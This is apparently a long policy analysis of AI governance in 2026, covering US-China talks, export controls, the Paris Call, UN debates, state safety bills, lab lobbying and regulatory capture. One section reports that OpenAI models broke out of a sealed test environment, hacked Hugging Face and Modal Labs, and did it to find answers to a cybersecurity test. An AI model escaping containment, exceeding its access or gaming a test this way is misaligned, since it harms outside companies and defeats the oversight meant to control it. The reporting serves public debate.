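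China's official account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) report Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The agreement may well exist, since such accounts leave a lot out. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work, and Bessent limited part of it to "major military actions", a term nobody has defined.

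The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on nothing that would change what a lab does. In an opinion piece for the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that their dialogue should next take up what developers have to do before they release a system, a topic that might lead to such an agreement. Exchanging testing methods would be a sensible first step, because neither country would have to show the other its models.

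### Can the US restrict chips and still get cooperation?

Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and also reach an understanding with it on safety. The week of the Shenzhen meeting was a small test of whether both are possible.

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need US licenses to import advanced chips, because Washington thinks these countries are unusually likely to pass them on to China. Data centers anywhere in the world need a license to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised to take any necessary countermeasures. Xi still met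 Trump and called for coordination on AI safety.

This is evidence for Amodei's position, and there is more from the Cold War. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for four decades, and during that time the two superpowers signed several arms treaties, including the one that put inspectors at Votkinsk.

Past cooperation is weaker evidence that China would agree to a slowdown than it seems, because China has so far given up nothing to cooperate on AI. A hotline and a sentence about human control don't limit what its labs can train. The arms treaties also covered missiles, while the export controls mostly covered other goods. In AI, the United States is withholding chips from China, and a slowdown would have to limit the use of chips too. China would have to accept a cap on its training while the United States kept more chips and could pull ahead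 if the agreement failed.

Chinese distrust of Anthropic makes this harder. The Fudan researchers, who are academics, not officials, cite reports that Anthropic sent engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. They also argue that the company's two red lines for military work, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect Americans. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect that a pause proposed by Anthropic would serve to keep China behind, especially since the company has written that China should stay behind.

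One compromise would be to sell China better chips on condition that they go to data centers that accept monitoring, similar to the IAEA's bargain over reactors. The offer would need to be generous. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under license, and Bessent says they have ordered few of them while China builds its own supply. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If Bessent is right that China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, Washington still has something valuable to trade, though its value would fall each year as China made progress.

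Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would also undermine verification, because inspectors can trace Nvidia's chips through American records but can't trace Chinese-made chips that way. Export controls therefore extend the time in which the United States could slow down without falling behind, but they also encourage China to build a chip industry that is harder to inspect.

The US can probably keep its controls on China while cooperating with it on incident warnings and testing methods, where neither side gives up much. Keeping them all during a long, verified slowdown is much less likely to work, because Washington would probably have to relax some in exchange for inspections. Amodei, however, is currently asking Congress for three bills that would tighten them.

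### A coalition without its leader

The labs' proposals overlap most on the coalition, but it has made less progress than the talks with China. Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to the G7, a group of seven large democracies, at a lunch in June. Altman was also there, but the lunch led to nothing binding.

France then sought an agreement without the United States. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc reported that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

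A company that signed the Paris Call can still decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate, so OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to little they weren't already doing. The shared alerts could be useful if the signers act on them. But a coalition meant to pressure outsiders through the chip supply can't do so without the United States, which controls much of it.

The Trump administration does want partners, but its offer would give allies access to American AI without any part in writing rules for it. At the United Nations in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told allies that the United States wanted them to share in AI's benefits. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that he also argued that fears about controlling AI did not justify a pause or new international rules.

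### The United Nations and the countries without a frontier lab

Support for a universal body grew quickly in the autumn. In the week of September 21, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed these statements but asked every country to take more concrete steps: license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement.

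Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to ABC News, Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Both also said that no one company or country should hold all the power of AI, which is in some tension with their proposals for American leadership.

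Neither company faced much risk that the Council would act on its request, because Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before, and the United States can veto whatever the Council might decide. But both companies were contradicting their own government in public, and Anthropic had recently suffered from a quarrel with it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not ask for a strong global regulator either. He said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique", and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He urged countries to promote open-source models, the kind Chinese companies mostly release. Such models appeal to governments that don't want to depend on American companies, but they are difficult to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, because nobody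 can recall a model once its weights are public.

China has been recruiting partners on these terms. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. In November it hosted the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, where a senior Chinese official said members had reached an important consensus on AI, as AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

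Fu's complaint about cliques is self-interested, but others without China's interests make a similar one. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, its governance can't be limited to a coalition of democracies. It wants the UN General Assembly to take up verification and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards. It would also give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition.

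Six of the United Nations' 193 members signed the Paris Call, which supports the complaint. The November chip rule is an even better example, since Washington decided which chips companies in Brazil and Indonesia may import for a purpose that has more to do with China than with either country. If an AI-designed disease spread, it would also reach countries that had no say in choosing the safety tests.

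A body of 193 countries would be slow, and most of them have no frontier lab to regulate. These are the usual objections to including every country, but a country can have a seat without a veto. CERN's council decides by simple majority, as Chatham House notes in an essay on using CERN as a model for AI. Countries without labs also have some leverage because they host data centers, buy AI products and, in some cases, make equipment that chip factories can't do without.

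A universal body would still not make anyone safer if it had no power over American and Chinese labs, however fairly it divided the votes. Chatham House considers the rivalry between those two countries one of the main obstacles, and it thinks founding an international institution is arguably harder now than in the years after the Second World War. It may be more realistic for Washington and Beijing to agree on inspections first, and for a wider body to take them over later. Other countries would then need the power to change the rules, or they would only be approving what the two powers had settled.

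On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Treaties usually take much longer than that to negotiate, but AI can change a lot in a year.

Burnham's proposed pact, which Hassabis endorsed a week later, rests on the principle that people must stay in control of AI, which hardly any government disputes. Xi and the 22 countries at the UN had already said the same, and Bessent says Trump accepts it for major military decisions. They have not said what would count as losing control, or who would be allowed into a lab to check. Britain will have a chance to press them when it leads the G20 next year. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to put AI at the center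 of the discussions and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it has no inspectors and its declarations don't bind its members.

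## How have the labs acted when lawmakers proposed binding rules?

Bills test a lab's position better than nonbinding declarations, which a lab risks little by endorsing, because bills carry penalties and starting dates. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have given frontier labs enforceable safety duties. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI fifteen months earlier. Google also opposed it. Anthropic gave it hesitant support after lawmakers softened it, partly at Anthropic's request.

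All three companies have since accepted some rules, though rarely the strictest version on offer.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Hesitant support, after amendments | Opposed | Vetoed |
| Ten-year bar on state AI laws, 2025 | Wanted federal law to override state laws | Amodei opposed it | Wanted federal law to override state laws | The Senate removed it |
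| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed, with complaints | In effect |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | No support until the governor had signed it | Supported | No clear position; a trade group opposed | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported at signing | Supported at signing | No clear position | Law, after a rewrite |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Supported | Supported | No clear position; a trade group opposed | Law |

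WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* notes that the trade group, the Chamber of Progress, lists Google as a partner, along with Apple and Amazon. Partners may not agree with every letter the group sends, so this is weak evidence of Google's own position.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, it would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks before release, be able to shut down a dangerous system, have a written safety protocol, and undergo outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce these requirements.

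Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup (2024) reported. In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that risks from biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that engineers might leave California (OpenAI, 2024).

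Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the rules but didn't call the tests, audits or shutdown requirement unreasonable.

OpenAI was turning down a binding California rule in favor of a voluntary federal one. A company can consistently want strict federal rules and no state ones, but OpenAI had no comparable federal rule to point to. The main safety bill that Kwon said it had endorsed, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which tested models only with the developer's agreement.

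On the same day, Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and argued against waiting for Congress. Anthropic (2024) agreed that national security might in theory belong with the federal government, but feared that Congress wouldn't act in time. It expected serious misuse of AI in as little as one to three years. More than two years later, Congress hasn't passed such a law.

Anthropic had first offered to support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists some of Anthropic's requests: abolish the new state agency for frontier models, stop requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power, and limit penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Lawmakers granted many of these. Amodei then judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though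 he said he was not certain. He liked that the bill required developers to be honest about their safety practices and made their liability depend partly on how good their protocols were.

Amodei still worried that the attorney general could ask a court to stop a company before any harm had occurred. Less than two years later, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government that kind of power. The two positions may be consistent, because Amodei also wrote in 2024 that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft, might make sense in as little as two or three years. But when lawmakers proposed a power to act before harm, Anthropic worked to narrow it. Its leaked draft bill of October 2026 again let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent.

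Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He complained that the bill ignored smaller models that might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models doing "even the most basic functions" (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). The first complaint is awkward for the labs, because they usually answer the charge that safety laws protect big companies by pointing out that small developers are exempt.

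### How SB 53 became acceptable

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a disclosure bill, which lawmakers repeatedly narrowed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes made "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the strictest duties begin | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
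| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from models used in-house | Public | Confidential summaries for state officials |
| Safety incidents | Broader | In some categories, only those that cause harm |

The maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a lab at the new threshold, and would be 0.02 percent for Alder, the invented lab that earns $5 billion.

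Anthropic was the only frontier lab that the committee named as a supporter of SB 53. After the law passed, Anthropic described it as "formalizing achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Anthropic's compliance document drew largely on policies it had followed since 2023, so for Anthropic the law did little more than write existing practices into law and make them harder to abandon.

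On August 11, 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Sparing companies from writing the same report twice is reasonable, but a CAISI agreement is voluntary and doesn't require a lab to publish anything. Under OpenAI's plan, a lab could therefore have satisfied a public disclosure law through a private agreement with the federal government.

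OpenAI also had a bitter dispute with Encode, a small advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. In October 2025 Encode's Nathan Calvin said that OpenAI had served him with a subpoena while the bill was before the legislature, asking for his private messages about SB 53. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Encode had to find lawyers while it was lobbying for the bill, which OpenAI didn't support.

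Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and eleven months later OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. In between, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules. This is probably because the law's final wording counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. OpenAI now wanted to close this gap, which industry opposition had helped create.

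OpenAI asked for a requirement that developers monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers hadn't realized that a model can be dangerous before release. He found OpenAI's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved while the bill was pending.

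### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was stricter than anything in SB 53 because it applied to the release itself, not only to what the company said about it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the amending bill as largely aligning the act with California's law. The rewrite dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and changed the definition of a large developer. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the original covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier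 models, while the amended version sets a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The original would have covered a lab that had spent $150 million on training and earned $200 million a year, but the amended version would exempt it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed the New York law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A weaker replacement for the law had already been agreed. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the California and New York laws should inspire Congress to build on them.

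The labs disagreed more sharply in Illinois. In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability even if their models helped to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that a company would have been protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. If a lab that had published those reports negligently released a model that helped somebody poison a city's water, the victims could not have recovered damages from it.

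Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). Lehane later told WIRED that OpenAI's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. His explanation is doubtful because the shield was the best-known part of the bill, but OpenAI did reject blanket safe harbors in its June blueprint.

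Both companies then supported SB 315, which requires annual audits by an independent third party. In April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a state senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, and it takes effect in January 2028.

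SB 315 restored the kind of audit that California had deleted a year earlier. OpenAI supported the bill, which is some evidence that the company had changed. But the auditor checks only whether a lab follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a lab could follow its framework fully and still release something risky.

### Europe's code of practice

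The European Union has a stronger law than any American state. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or 15 million euros if that is more. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act scheduled these powers to start in August 2026. Alder could face a fine of $150 million in Europe, and at most $1 million for a violation in California.

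The code of practice, published in July 2025, is an optional way to show compliance with the Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign agree to keep a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, although Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

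The labs' signatures are weaker evidence that they support the law than they seem. A lab that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and persuade regulators that its own methods are good enough, so signing is often easier, even for a company that opposes the law. The labs have at least agreed to work under a regulator that can withdraw a model, a power that OpenAI's blueprint would not give CAISI.

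### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium that June. He called it too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. OpenAI and Google had already asked the White House for preemption of state laws in March. When Senator Cruz asked Altman in May about a ten-year "learning period" for the states, Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant, but that one light-touch federal approach sounded great to him. He did not endorse the learning period, but OpenAI's own plan would have replaced state laws with a voluntary partnership, so the practical difference for a lab would have been small.

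The effort continued after the Senate vote. In August OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules", saying that 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures. Only a handful of them dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the figure is little evidence of the burden of laws like SB 53. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote a year later that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He argued, according to The Next Web, that some of the firms now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

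### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

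Obernolte and Trahan's narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of the eleven would require disclosure, incident reports and outside audits.

The strongest federal proposal is a Senate bill that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. When Stan wrote in September, the negotiators had not published a text and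 were still arguing about who should test the models.

The labs' own drafts are the best guide to how they would respond to binding rules. OpenAI's June blueprint does not give the government the power to block a release. In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have that power, but its October draft would require the government to sue first and would leave the model available until a judge agreed to block it. Under the Senate plan, as Reuters described it, the government would block the model and the company would then have to sue. If the case took two months, the public would bear the risk during that time under Anthropic's draft, while the company would lose sales under the Senate plan. Hassabis's proposal, in its mandatory stage, is closer to the Senate plan, but Google has not adopted it as company policy.

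### Lobbying and donations

OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to just over $3 million over the same three years. Alphabet, which has many other interests in Washington, spent close to $15 million in 2024. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024, while the legislature was considering SB 1047.

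The largest sums have gone to elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025, and gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. According to Wikipedia's article on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Leading the Future announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the New York Assembly.

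In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

These figures show how much a company cares about policy, but not what it wants. Federal lobbying reports list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took. OpenAI's total covers copyright and energy as well as safety, and Alphabet's is so broad that it reveals almost nothing about its lobbying on AI safety. The figures also leave out indirect lobbying money, such as dues paid to trade groups.

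Donations to a group with a stated purpose are more informative. Brockman's gifts were personal, and OpenAI can fairly say they aren't company policy. But they still complicate its record, because OpenAI praised the RAISE Act while its president helped fund a campaign against the man who wrote it. A legislator thinking about sponsoring a similar bill would probably pay more attention to the campaign than to the praise.

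### The case that the labs want to capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics of the AI labs describe three ways this could happen.

The simplest way a safety law can favor large labs is through fixed costs. Suppose that obeying the law costs any company $10 million a year for staff, audits and reports. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $5 billion, but 20 percent for a startup that earns $50 million. Sacks relies on this argument when he calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, made a similar argument about OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that monitoring models in training would burden "smaller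 upstarts" and could protect established labs from competition. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs that large firms can.

Labs can also gain by supplying the expertise, as Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise any that got in the company's way. Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that it already does, so its rivals would have to catch up while it carried on as before.

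Karpf is particularly skeptical of embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills who worked beside those employees for $80,000 would eventually apply to join them. If the lab's funders paid evaluators the full salary, the evaluators would depend on the company's goodwill. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud while earning large fees from Enron.

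Finally, public alarm can be good for business. A hospital frightened of AI may prefer to buy it from the company with the best reputation for safety. After OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its hacking abilities, Business Insider's Pranav Dixit observed that the company got to advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for restraint. Karpf notes that Anthropic was warning about the dangers of its industry while preparing to sell shares to the public, and was not worried enough to delay the sale.

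Academic researchers have been more concerned that AI companies will weaken or prevent regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems lawmakers consider.

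The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies. If Sacks is right, lawmakers should be suspicious of strict rules that large labs support, whereas if the experts are right, they should be suspicious when a bill becomes weak enough for the labs to support it. The history of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits the experts' account better. Lawmakers reduced penalties, removed audits and dropped New York's limit on risky releases, and none of these changes burdened startups.

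### What the labs can say in reply

The usual answer to the argument about costs is that the laws exempt small companies. SB 53's strictest provisions don't apply to a startup earning $50 million, so it doesn't face the 20 percent burden in the example. Sacks's "long tail" of small custom models would mostly be exempt too, because few businesses that adapt a model for their own use have trained one with 10²⁶ operations.

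But a threshold doesn't remove the advantage of size. A challenger earning $600 million would spend 1.7 percent of its revenue on the same $10 million of compliance, eight times the share the $5 billion lab pays. It is also a more serious competitor than the startup. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would take on $10 million in new costs for $20 million in new sales. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing the duties in as revenue rises, or by paying for newly covered firms' audits.

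Exemptions also carry safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

After Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, Amodei replied in October 2025 that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. His argument is persuasive about startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't address companies that want to replace Claude, which are the ones regulatory capture would keep out.

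Amodei's better defense is that he has asked for rules that would slow Anthropic down and reduce its sales. The waiting period he proposes between models would hurt the leading lab at least as much as its followers, and so would the liability he wants to preserve. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself seems too strong, since Amodei has asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and to take the power to block training. But Karpf's point about salaries still holds, because evaluators required by law could still be paid too little to be independent.

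Kimura thought that OpenAI's proposed rules might both protect the public and give OpenAI an advantage. A seat-belt law can save lives even if the company that makes the best seat belts lobbied for it. Regulatory capture becomes a serious problem when a company gains its advantage from a part of the rule that adds no safety, or when it gets lawmakers to remove a part that does.

### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

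A lab's support for a bill is more convincing before the bill's fate is settled, because opposing it afterwards achieves nothing. Anthropic backed SB 53 while trade groups were still fighting it. OpenAI did not, but its timing improved with SB 315, which it supported while the Illinois legislature was debating it.

Anthropic sought amendments to SB 1047 that mostly reduced what officials could do, and its 2026 draft bill was weaker than its published framework. OpenAI, by contrast, asked for SB 53 to be extended. The extension would have imposed real burdens, since OpenAI says its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a significant amount of computing power. But OpenAI had already started to take on those burdens after the Hugging Face attack, so a law would mainly have extended them to its competitors. The same is true of its support in August 2026 for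 a California bill on children's use of chatbots. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that the bill built on safety measures it had already advanced through its own products.

Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is probably the best evidence of sincerity in the three companies' legislative records, because Anthropic was turning down a benefit. The bill's liability shield would have protected it as well as OpenAI. A company with a reputation for care may have less to fear from lawsuits than its rivals do, but few companies would choose to remain liable for a catastrophe just to keep their competitors liable too.

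Google has given observers much less to judge. It opposed SB 1047 and signed the European code, but it has not formally backed anything like Hassabis's proposal that models should have to pass a test before release. Backing such a requirement while one of its own models was waiting for approval would be strong evidence that Google supports binding rules.

No lab has yet faced that situation under an American statute, because no state or federal law lets a regulator hold back a frontier model for failing a safety test. The Senate bill could give a regulator that power. Lehane expects a national law to become possible early in 2027, when a new Congress begins, and has said it should include a mechanism for pausing development. Once senators publish the bill's text, OpenAI will have to say whether the government or the company would control that mechanism, and Anthropic will have to say whether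 a model should stay on the market while a court decides.

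## What has the US government done so far, with the labs and against them?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so in 2026 the Trump administration made policy through executive orders, export controls, military contracts and a voluntary accord. It mostly told labs that asked for oversight to regulate themselves, though officials acted within days when they wanted something from a lab.

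### The June order and two compulsory restrictions

On June 2, 2026, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The test is classified. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

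The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The order also addresses only the danger of hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking, or one that was mainly good at AI research.

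The review was not very new for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that both had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The order offered a similar arrangement to the NSA and other security agencies.

The same month, the administration showed that it could act without a lab's consent by using export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

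OpenAI could learn the standard for GPT-5.6 only from what had happened to its competitor. If Fable 5 found 100 serious flaws in a set of programs and another lab's new model finds 70, that lab can't tell whether officials would call the results similar. A published threshold would settle this, but the threshold in the June order is secret.

These restrictions may also make the voluntary review hard for a large lab to refuse. A lab has a reason to decline, because showing its model to the NSA may give officials the evidence they need to hold the model back. But declining risks a government order after launch, when customers already depend on the model, and for a large lab that is probably worse.

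### The Hugging Face breach

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research prototype had broken out of a sealed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then used stolen passwords and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to the tests, Nolan writes. The models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

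The June review could have done little about this. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so there was no launch to trigger a review. Officials had examined GPT-5.6 and restricted its rollout, but those restrictions covered which customers could use the model, not how OpenAI tested it.

### What the lab employees asked for

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

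In the statement, they asked for preparation and did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one. Their request was much weaker than the demands in Amodei's essays later that year. It is still useful, because a government that waited until a slowdown was urgent would have no agreed way to check that one was happening.

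Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reports, so the statement was not a revolt by staff against their bosses. The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone, an argument that also excuses each company for carrying on in the meantime.

The president was not receptive. By mid-September he had dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

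### A standards body without a supervisor

On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. The idea came from Hassabis's July proposal for an American body like FINRA. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), there was no consensus on how to proceed.

Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

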